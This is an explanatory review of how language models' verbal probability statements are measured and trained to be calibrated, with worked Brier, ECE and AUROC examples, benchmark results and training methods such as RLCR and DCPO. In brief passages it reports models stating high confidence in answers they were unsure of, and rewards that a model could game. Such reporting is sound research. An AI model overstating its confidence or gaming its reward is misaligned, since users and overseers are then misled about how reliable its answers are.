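# Techniques for calibrating language models' verbal probability statements

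## Probability statements and how their calibration is measured

A large language model can attach a probability to what it writes. For example, if someone asks, "Will State A and State B sign a ceasefire by 30 June?", the model might answer, "Likely, about 70%." Both the word and the number are stated probabilities, because the model wrote them in its answer and nobody had to compute them from its internals. Such statements are calibrated if events that the model puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time, events that it puts at 10% happen about 10% of the time, and so on.

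A single outcome is almost no evidence of whether a model's probabilities are well calibrated. If a model gives a 70% chance that a war will end by 30 June and the war continues past that date, the 70% may still have been right, because about three in ten events given that probability should not happen. Only a long record of forecasts can show whether about 70% of the events the model gives a 70% chance happen.

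The word "likely" can also mean different probabilities to different people. The classic account of this problem is Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), which discusses a US intelligence estimate from March 1951 that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent, who sat on the CIA board responsible for the estimate, what odds that meant. Kent had in mind about 65 to 35 in favour, but the official and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

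Kent proposed a chart that assigned numbers to five phrases: "almost certain" (93% ± 6 points), "probable" (75% ± 12), "chances about even" (50% ± 10), "probably not" (30% ± 10) and "almost certainly not" (7% ± 5). He accepted "likely" as a synonym for "probable", so the ceasefire answer would pass, because 70% lies between 63% and 87%. He wanted to reserve "possible" for things whose odds nobody could estimate, and never to put an adjective in front of it. Colleagues he called the "poets" objected that the chart was falsely precise, and he gave up on printing it in every estimate, though intelligence agencies have since adopted official likelihood scales. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the linguistic evidence and supports his complaint about loose usage, reporting that people use and understand "possible" for anything between 17% and 89%.

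### Two meanings of "confidence"

Research on language models uses "confidence" for two quantities. One is the probability that the model's own answer is right, as when it names Canberra as the capital of Australia and adds "95%". The other is the probability that an event will occur, such as a 70% chance of a ceasefire. On a yes/no question, each converts into the other. For example, a model that answers "no ceasefire, 70% sure" has given a ceasefire a 30% probability.

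Most of the published evidence concerns the first quantity, because researchers can test it on questions with known answers (trivia, mathematics, exam items) and get results the same day. People who want forecasts usually care about the second quantity. The distinction also changes what "overconfident" means.

### Ten forecasts, scored

Here are ten invented forecasts for the first half of a year, with the ceasefire among them.

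| Will it happen by 30 June? | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A's parliament passes a budget | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| State C's president stays in office | 90% | yes | 0.01 |
| A and B sign a ceasefire | 70% | no | 0.49 |
| A and B exchange prisoners | 70% | yes | 0.09 |
| B reopens its border with A | 70% | no | 0.49 |
| C's central bank cuts interest rates | 70% | yes | 0.09 |
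| State D holds its postponed election | 70% | no | 0.49 |
| C leaves its customs union | 10% | no | 0.01 |
| D tests a nuclear weapon | 10% | no | 0.01 |
| A third state enters the war between A and B | 10% | no | 0.01 |

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The last column adds up to 1.70, so the score is 0.17. Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25.

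Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across groups of similar forecasts, weighted by group size. Both of the 90% events happened, a gap of 10 points. Two of the five 70% events happened, or 40%, a gap of 30 points. None of the three 10% events happened, a gap of 10 points. The ECE is therefore 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.20, or 20 points.

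That figure is somewhat unreliable. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 90% twice will most often be right both times, yet ECE counts the gap between 90% and 100% as error. ECE also depends on how the forecasts are grouped. Putting the 90% and 70% forecasts into one group lowers it to 0.16 without changing any forecast. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) list both faults, statistical bias and sensitivity to the choice of groups, in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. Some benchmarks report a root-mean-square (RMS) version, here 0.22, which squares the gaps before averaging them and so gives large gaps more weight.

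AUROC measures discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to what turns out true, which neither number captures. It is the share of pairs, each made of one event that happened and one that did not, in which the event that happened had the higher probability, counting ties as half. Here there are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The event that happened had the higher probability in 18 of them, and the two were tied at 70% in the other 6, so AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

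A forecaster might know only that four in ten events of this kind happen (the base rate) and say 40% every time.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.875 |
| 40% every time | 0.24 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50% every time | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| The model, with 90/70/10 changed to 100/40/0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.875 |

The 40% forecaster is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it gives a ceasefire the same probability as a nuclear test. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) make this point in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, where they criticize the field's habit of treating calibration as the main test of confidence. They add that calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the forecaster. The constant 40% matches the share of all ten events that happened, but only one of the four events tied to the war between A and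 B happened, so on those four it is 15 points too high.

The last row of the table relies on hindsight, but it shows that relabelling the model's probabilities can fully correct their calibration without changing AUROC, as long as the forecasts stay in the same order.

The Brier score reacts to both qualities. A standard identity, the Murphy decomposition, splits it into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

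For the ten forecasts that is 0.05 − 0.12 + 0.24 = 0.17. The first term is the weighted average of the squared gaps. The second, resolution, measures how far the groups' observed frequencies (100%, 40% and 0%) spread around the overall 40%. The third, uncertainty, is the score of a forecaster who always says 40%, and it depends only on the events. Methods with similar calibration errors can differ in resolution. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of getting a model's confidence and found ECEs between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to separate statistically. Yet one of the three had more than double the resolution of stated confidence. The pooled ECEs come from different sets of questions, so the comparison is a bit rough.

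"Overconfident" means different things depending on whether the ten probabilities are read as forecasts of events or as answers. As forecasts, they average 56%, but 40% of the events happened, so they were too high on average. As answers, the three 10% forecasts become "no, 90% sure", so average confidence is 80%, while the model is right 70% of the time. The Brier score is 0.17 under both readings, but AUROC moves from 0.875 to 0.857 because it now compares right answers with wrong ones, rather than events that happened with events that didn't. Anyone comparing two published AUROCs needs to know which reading each uses.

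### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Suppose a forecaster believes that the ceasefire has probability p but states q. The squared error will be (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not, so the forecaster expects a score of

S(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Differentiating with respect to q gives

dS/dq = −2p(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)q = 2(q − p)

The expected score falls as q increases toward p and rises as q moves past it, so it is lowest at q = p. A forecaster who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70%, 0.25 from reporting 50%, and 0.30 from reporting 100%. Misstating a belief worsens the expected score by (q − p)².

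A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The plain distance between forecast and outcome is not proper. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which has slope 1 − 2p at every stated probability q. If the forecaster's belief p is 70%, the slope is negative, so the forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by saying 100%. ECE is not proper either, since a forecaster can drive it to zero by always stating the base rate, whatever it knows about individual cases. A proper score removes the incentive to misstate a belief but can't make the belief well founded.

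### Where models stand on questions with known answers

ConfidenceBench is a useful test of how good stated probabilities are before anyone tries to improve them. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran it on 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It has 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions in four equal groups: spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, recall of particular words in well-known books, and "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Models must choose one of four options and give the probability that it is right as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model answered the full set three times. Their scores can be compared with 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25%, and with the score of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question.

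The last column below, which is not in the paper, gives the Brier score a model would get by stating its overall accuracy every time.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
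| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best models' numbers carry real information, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were worth no more than repeating "69%". Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. The volunteer gained more over a constant than any model in the table, despite getting fewer questions right than most of them. Still, the mix of questions probably flatters everyone. A model that merely recognises an unknowable question can say 25% and collect credit for discrimination. (The stronger models did say 25% there, and were right more often than that.)

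Calibration looks much worse on harder questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-written academic questions, and the November 2026 version of Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard lists each model's accuracy and the RMS calibration error of its stated confidence. Claude Opus 4.6, joint best on ConfidenceBench, has 34% accuracy and an error of 46 points. The top entry has 55% accuracy and an error of 39 points, while the runner-up has 46.5% accuracy and an error of only 20. The first models tested did worse, with accuracy below 10% and errors above 80. But part of the error comes from how the questions were chosen, because the organisers admitted only those that had stumped several leading models, which tends to select confident mistakes.

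Miscalibration nearly disappears on easy questions. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports ECEs of 0.048 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.029 for DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions, of which each model got more than 90% right. These are loose estimates because each model made only eight or nine errors. Two side findings may matter more. When the models were asked for their confidence again in equivalent words, it moved by 4 to 8 points on average. The benchmark's automatic marking had also scored several correct answers as wrong, which can't be distinguished from overconfidence without checking the marking.

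Calibration also depends on the type of task, even for recent models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on a chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 98% confidence on average and was right 97% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro also stated 98% but was right 84% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, stating 89% and being right 97% of the time. When models from six labs had to find answers in a folder full of irrelevant documents, accuracy fell to between 67% and 81%, and Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The exact rates are uncertain, because an audit of the grading left several of the study's conclusions in doubt. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), two GPT-6 models judged whether texts contained invented claims, and their confidence exceeded their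 accuracy by 16 and 18 percentage points.

Calibration also varies by language. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found that models were better calibrated in English than in the other languages studied, and that stated numbers were the worst calibrated of the confidence signals compared. For African languages, *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) measured a very high ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence on a multiple-choice exam.

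Even when stated probabilities are informative, they may not reflect what a particular model knows about itself. Moran (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, collected yes/no confidence judgements from 20 models on six benchmarks and asked whether models that differ in confidence also differ in performance. Once he removed the items on which all models agreed, the link between confidence and performance collapsed. This suggests that models share a sense of which questions are hard but have little sense of their own particular gaps.

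Developers publish little about their models' calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine recent model families and found no calibration results. However, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that it had found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

### How forecasts differ from trivia

One recent experiment falls between trivia and forecasting because the outcomes came after the probabilities. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, with a probability for each. The same family of models then spent about three weeks on them. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the average stated probability was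 61.7%, but the models settled only nine (10.3%). The probabilities were far too high, with an ECE of 0.513 and a Brier score of 0.351, which is worse than giving 50% for every problem. Their ranking was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The models settled 4 of the 17 problems rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the remaining 70. Asking for 100 problems with at least an even chance of success may itself have pushed the stated probabilities up.

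Geopolitical questions differ from trivia partly because their answers don't exist yet. Kent distinguished judgements about a hidden fact, such as whether an airfield is military, from judgements about what another government will do when it may not have decided. In trivia, all the uncertainty comes from what the model doesn't know, so a model that knew enough could always say 0 or 100%. But someone who had read both governments' cabinet papers might still honestly put the chance of a ceasefire at 70%. The best achievable Brier score on forecasts is therefore above zero, and nobody knows by how much.

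Testers also have to wait for outcomes. They can't get an uncontaminated result on the ceasefire until 30 June, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. A backtest is quicker because it uses events that have already been resolved and limits the model to information from before the forecast date. However, the answer can still leak in through training data or a misdated web page, in which case the test measures memory rather than forecasting.

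The shortage of events also makes calibration hard to measure. Suppose the things a model calls 70% happen 60% of the time. In n independent forecasts, the observed share has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), so two standard deviations equal the ten-point gap when n is 96. But world events are not independent. The ceasefire, the prisoner exchange and the border reopening all depend on the same war. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.1, n forecasts give as much information about the average as n / (1 + 0.1(n − 1)) independent ones, so 96 forecasts are equivalent to about nine independent ones. Khaitan and colleagues had the same difficulty in mathematics, where five of the nine successes came from two clusters of linked problems.

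A trivia question will have the same answer next year, but the rate at which wars like this one end in a ceasefire can also shift with a new government or a new weapon. A model whose 70% was accurate for one decade's conflicts may therefore be off for the next decade's. The model's knowledge also stops at some date unless someone supplies it with news.

Deciding whether a predicted event happened can be difficult. If envoys sign a ceasefire on 29 June and one parliament rejects it on 2 July, it may be unclear whether that counts as a ceasefire. Even in mathematics, Khaitan and colleagues had to drop eight of their 100 conjectures because they were already solved and five more because the wording gave no sound target.

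The ceasefire question allows only two outcomes, but a free-answer forecast, such as "Who will lead State A's government on 1 January?", has no list of options. The model names a person and attaches a probability, say 40%. The two meanings of confidence coincide here, because the probability that the answer is right is the probability that this person will be in office. But 40% may be a bold claim if there are ten candidates, and 50% no longer indicates complete ignorance. Grading also requires judgement. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, confidence and correctness in open-ended text still lack agreed definitions.

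Free-form answers also allow a coherence check that a single yes/no probability does not: the probabilities of rival answers to one question should sum to one. Matta and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 short factual questions from a Qwen reasoning model, asked for its confidence in each answer, and added up the confidences over the distinct answers. The totals differed from one by 5.06 on average, because the model gave different answers to the same question and said it was nearly certain of each.

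## Training a model to state the right probability

Developers don't normally train models to be right seven times in ten when they say "70%". Advocates of calibration training want to change this, so that a single ordinary answer includes a probability the reader can use without adjustment. The alternatives take more computation for each question. *Uncertainty Distillation* (Hager, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) compares its trained models, which add a few words to one answer, with a method that needs 20 sampled answers and a second model to group them by meaning. Other methods use the probability a model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word), but users of commercial models often can't see these probabilities.

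Token probabilities also depend on wording. A model that is sure Canberra is the capital of Australia may still give a low probability to each particular way of writing it, because there are many. Partly for this reason, Lin, Hilton and Evans ran what they believe was the first experiment in which a model learned to state calibrated confidence in its own answers (*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, 2022).

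### From question types to single questions

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, mostly addition and subtraction. Each question was paired with GPT-3's answer and a target confidence, which was GPT-3's success rate on that type of question. They acknowledge that this target is crude. For example, "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low target because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplication questions wrong.

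They then tested the model on other kinds of arithmetic, where the skill carried over only in part. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, its stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.220, better than a constant chosen on the training questions (0.341) and token probabilities (0.374). The model was still underconfident on these questions, which were much easier for it than the ones it had trained on. On multiplication and division it scored 0.155, no better than the constant (0.153) and worse than token probabilities (0.104).

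In one variant, the model used five labels instead of percentages. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than "lowest" to "highest", which suggests that the labels got their meaning from training rather than from ordinary English.

Later work sets a target for each question instead of each type. Hager and colleagues give the clearest recipe, shown here with invented numbers:

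1. Ask the model the same question 100 times and group the answers that mean the same thing. Suppose that 70 say Canberra, 25 say Sydney and 5 say Melbourne.
2. Use a large set of questions with known answers to find out how often an answer with a given share is right. If answers with a 70% share are right only 55% of the time, Canberra's probability becomes 55%.
3. Convert the probability into one of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", each covering 20 percentage points. Canberra gets "medium confidence".
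4. Append the phrase to the answer and fine-tune the model on "Canberra (medium confidence)".

Other versions write the fraction of sampled answers that are correct into the response, instead of using the shares. Both approaches use repeated sampling only during training.

On a benchmark of questions about social situations, this training gave a small Llama model an AUROC of 0.784, compared with 0.601 for the 20-sample method and 0.545 for asking the untrained model for its confidence. Step 2 accounts for a good part of the gain, since AUROC was only 0.680 without it. Hager and colleagues did not report ECE, because their five phrases have no agreed numerical values.

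Training also made the model less accurate. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, it got 53% right after training, compared with 61% when the researchers only prompted it for a confidence level. One reason may be that the training set includes wrong answers. An example such as "Sydney (low confidence)" trains the model to express doubt, but also to write "Sydney". In a smaller model, raising the number of wrong answers per question from zero to three improved AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 but cut accuracy from 53% to 45%.

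### What happens without the wrong answers

Leaving wrong answers out of the training data can ruin the training. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, after publicly registering the plan and the criteria for success. Gemma answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the target confidence rose with the number of right answers, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Following the plan, Cacioli kept only the 1,107 questions on which Gemma's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it falsehoods.

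Almost all the remaining targets were high, so the model learned to state high confidence whatever the question. On new trivia questions, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57% to 50%. The registered rules required stopping.

Cacioli then put the other 893 questions back, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from matching the right confidence to the right question. However, the model trained on unshuffled targets stated either 5% or 95% almost every time. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%, giving an ECE of about 0.18.

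The two clusters come from the training data. Gemma got 85% of the questions either right all ten times or wrong all ten times, so few training targets fell between 0% and 100%. Putting the questions back did not restore accuracy, which stayed at 50%. This fix was not part of the registered plan, and the evidence for it comes from one model and one training run.

The study also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample signal and concludes that the trained model recovered about three quarters of it. That comparison is misleading because the ten-sample signal counts right answers, so it can't be computed for a question whose answer is unknown.

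### Scoring the stated number directly

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *ConfTuner* against using constructed targets at all. They say that averaging over a question type ignores differences between the questions, and that repeated sampling takes a lot of compute and gives noisy estimates. Their method needs only one answer per question, marked right or wrong.

The model writes its answer, then "Confidence:" and a whole number from 0 to 100. Before it settles on a number, it assigns a probability to each of the 101 possibilities. Let qᵢ be the probability that it writes i, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training minimizes

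loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

The loss is the average Brier score over the numbers the model might write, weighted by how likely it is to write each one. If the model is equally likely to write 90% or 30% and the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.45. Training reduces this loss by making the model more likely to write 30% and less likely to write 90%. If the answer is right, training makes 90% more likely instead.

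Each right answer pushes the model's stated probability up and each wrong answer pushes it down, and over many similar questions these pushes balance at the true success rate. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the expected loss is smallest when the model puts all its probability on the whole-number percentage nearest that rate. A single right-or-wrong mark is a very noisy estimate of the rate, but the model can pool the marks from questions it treats as similar. The same loss would work with news events whose outcomes are known in place of quiz questions.

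Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, and tested them on HotpotQA and four other benchmarks. Average expected calibration error fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.439 to 0.188 for a Mistral model of the same size. For a Qwen model it fell only from 0.378 to 0.287, and it was still 0.421 on HotpotQA itself. So even if a loss is lowest when the model states the right probabilities, training on it may not produce a model that does.

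The training needs only 2,000 answers and four minutes on four graphics processors. SaySelf, an earlier method that samples 100 answers to each question, took two hours. The trained Llama model could also rate another model's answers. Its confidence in GPT-4o's answers had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. This offers a way to get better probabilities for a model that outsiders can't train.

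### Long answers

A paragraph that makes ten claims needs more than one probability at the end. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) judge such a paragraph by its readers' forecasts. A reader sees the text and later assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The text is calibrated for that reader if the reader's probabilities are calibrated.

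Researchers trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. In the first, the model wrote many paragraphs on the same topic, and a second model merged them into one, adding confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. If nine paragraphs in ten named the same band as the answer to a music question, the merged text would give that answer a probability of about 90%. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on the merged paragraphs.

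The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each response and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score well. A simulated reader took the model's paragraph and a trivia question, extracted the possible answers and gave each a probability. The reward was the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. A paragraph that leads the reader to give the right answer 60% scores −0.51, and one that leads the reader to give it 5% scores −3.0, so expressing uncertainty among several candidates scores better than being confidently wrong. The reward also included a penalty when the reader's probabilities did not sum to one.

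Readers were told to ignore what they already knew. Those who read these paragraphs made better-calibrated forecasts than those who read the output of a version trained only for factual accuracy, and they were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the advantage held on science and biomedical questions and on biographies of 500 people, a task the model had not trained on.

Some of the improvement on biographies may come from the model making vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. Band and colleagues give this explanation for a surprising gain in accuracy on that task. The calibration is also specific to the kind of reader in the test, so someone who brings outside knowledge, or who takes "fairly sure" to mean something else, may not get the same benefit.

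### A reward for honest confidence

For short answers, the reward can be much simpler. In Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model reasons about a question, gives an answer, considers how uncertain it is, and states a probability q. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward in their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), is

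R = c − (q − c)²

| | Model states 90% | Model states 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 | 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 − 0.81 = −0.81 | 0 − 0.09 = −0.09 |

One might worry that this would teach a model to give deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence, which are perfectly calibrated. The expected reward shows why it doesn't. For an answer that is right with probability p, it equals

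p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the stated probability q equals p, the answer's chance of being correct, and it is then p². Because p² grows with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's actual chance of being correct. A deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% earns zero. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct earns 0.09 on average if the model says 30%, and −0.27 if it says 90%.

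If the penalty were logarithmic instead of squared, an honest 50% answer would receive an average reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19, and the deliberately wrong answer would receive a higher one. Damani and colleagues prove that the squared penalty avoids this problem, as does a suitably scaled version of any bounded proper scoring rule.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a version of HotpotQA with some of the evidence removed, then tested it on that dataset and six other benchmarks with known answers.

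| | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Six others: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on the training task, while lowering accuracy by about one point. On the other benchmarks it halved the error to 21 points, which is still high. Damani and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the model can still give high confidence to several contradictory answers. A version trained on mathematics was also less well calibrated outside its training task, with an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere.

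Most of the improvement comes from the reward, not the extra reflection. When the researchers prompted the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was still 0.09.

### Why rewarding correctness alone does damage

The usual reward for training reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knows, and a confident error gets 0, just as admitting ignorance does. A guess with a 10% chance of being right is therefore always worth making, and the reward does not discourage the model from stating 95% confidence in it.

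*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason for overconfidence. The reward depends only on the total probability that the model gives to right responses. Without a term that keeps its responses varied, the model can reach the maximum reward by putting all its probability on a single right response to each training question. It then carries this certainty over to new questions, where its response may be wrong.

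The evidence that correctness-only training damages stated probabilities is more mixed than the argument suggests. Ma and colleagues measured overconfidence as the part of ECE where confidence exceeds accuracy. After correctness-only training of Qwen3-8B on mathematics, this rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated ones, because accuracy rose by 11 points and slightly narrowed the gap with stated confidence. But the AUROC of the stated probabilities fell from 0.609 to 0.532. Similarly, in the RLCR experiment, ECE improved on the training task, while AUROC fell and ECE got worse on other tasks. So the harm shows up mainly in discrimination and on unfamiliar questions, and measuring only ECE on the training task would miss it.

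Ma and colleagues also argue that adding a calibration term to the correctness reward, as RLCR does, creates a conflict between accuracy and calibration. Right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so making them more likely also raises average confidence, which an overconfident model needs to lower. They prove that under these conditions the update that improves accuracy fastest works against the one that improves calibration.

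DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization) rewards a response's answer and its stated confidence separately. The reasoning and answer tokens get the usual reward for correctness. The confidence tokens get a reward based on the distance between the stated number and a target. The target is a weighted average of the model's success rate over several attempts at the question and the correctness of the particular response (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If two of eight attempts are right and the weights are equal, the target is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 62.5% for the right responses and 12.5% for the wrong ones.

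The proof that DCPO leads to honest confidence assumes a proper scoring rule, but the reward uses plain distance from the target, which isn't one. In the example, a model that can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones should say 25%, but it would get a higher reward by saying 12.5%, the target for six of the eight responses.

Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, DCPO had 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128, while RLCR had 56.5% and 0.139. Separate rewards thus mainly improved accuracy. But RLCR may not be less accurate in general. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained the same Qwen model with each method, and RLCR got 65.3% on eight mathematics benchmarks, DCPO 64.7%, and correctness-only training 64.2%. A conflict between two updates at one moment in training may not noticeably affect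 the final model.

### Models that rarely say a low number

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining error to how a model states its confidence before reinforcement learning begins. They sampled ten responses per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. All three models nearly always stated one of a few high confidence values, even when their answers were wrong, and fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 50%.

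Reinforcement learning has trouble changing this because it learns only from what the model produces. If the model never says 30%, it never finds out that 30% would have earned more. Suppose it states the value i with probability πᵢ, that this value earns an average reward uᵢ, and that the average over all values is J. The gradient, which sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that value, is

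πᵢ (uᵢ − J)

Suppose a model gets a question right 30% of the time and can state only 95% or 30% as its confidence. Under the Brier part of the reward, stating 95% gets −0.63 on average and stating 30% gets −0.21. The gradient towards 30% is the probability that the model states 30%, multiplied by how much that answer's reward exceeds the model's average reward. If the model states 30% half the time, the gradient is 0.5 × 0.211 = 0.106. If it states 30% only once in a hundred responses, the gradient is 0.01 × 0.42 = 0.004, about 25 times smaller, although the difference in reward between the two answers is the same.

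Throughout RLCR training, Qwen3-8B stated few different confidence values per question. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on MATH-500, an easier benchmark, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

CalibSFT is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each response gets a target probability halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own correctness (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 20 of the 50 responses are right, the right ones get 70% and the wrong ones get 20%. The average target is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%, which equals the success rate, so giving right responses higher targets doesn't bias the average.

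As with Gemma, the model got many questions right every time or wrong every time, and 61% of the targets were exactly 0% or 100%. CalibSFT therefore draws the same number of responses for each target value. To handle wrong answers, it trains the model on the confidence statements from all responses, but on the reasoning and answers from correct responses only.

Wang and colleagues tested the result on 16 benchmarks, eight in mathematics, the subject of the training, and eight in general reasoning and knowledge.

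| | Mathematics: accuracy | AUROC | ECE | General: accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Reward for correctness only | 64.2% | 0.732 | 0.315 | 43.9% | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| CalibSFT alone | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.713 | 0.182 |
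| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.782 | 0.122 | 44.0% | 0.681 | 0.324 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.851 | 0.104 | 44.8% | 0.728 | 0.173 |

CalibSFT improved average ECE, Brier score and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods in the study, in both groups of benchmarks, and did not reduce average accuracy for any of them. On general questions, CalibSFT alone reduced ECE but worsened discrimination, and the reinforcement learning stage then improved discrimination by more than CalibSFT had worsened it.

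The table also shows that RLCR works better without CalibSFT than one might expect from the gradient argument. Wang and colleagues report that AUROC did not improve during their RLCR training run, yet on the mathematics benchmarks RLCR raised it from 0.719 to 0.824. A model can apparently learn a lot about which answers to doubt even when it states only a few different probabilities, all of them high.

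Results remain weakest on the general benchmarks. After CalibSFT and RLCR, the model's Brier score on them was 0.232, while a model that stated the average accuracy of 45.7% every time would score 0.248. RLCR without CalibSFT scored 0.311, which is worse than always stating the average.

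## Estimating confidence from agreement among repeated answers

Some of the training methods above build their targets by asking a model the same question many times. Agreement among the repeated answers can also serve directly as a measure of confidence, with no training. Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* that a stated probability may reflect a way of talking that the model picked up in training. The model's answers over many tries may therefore be more informative. The method needs only the text of the answers, so it also works on closed commercial models.

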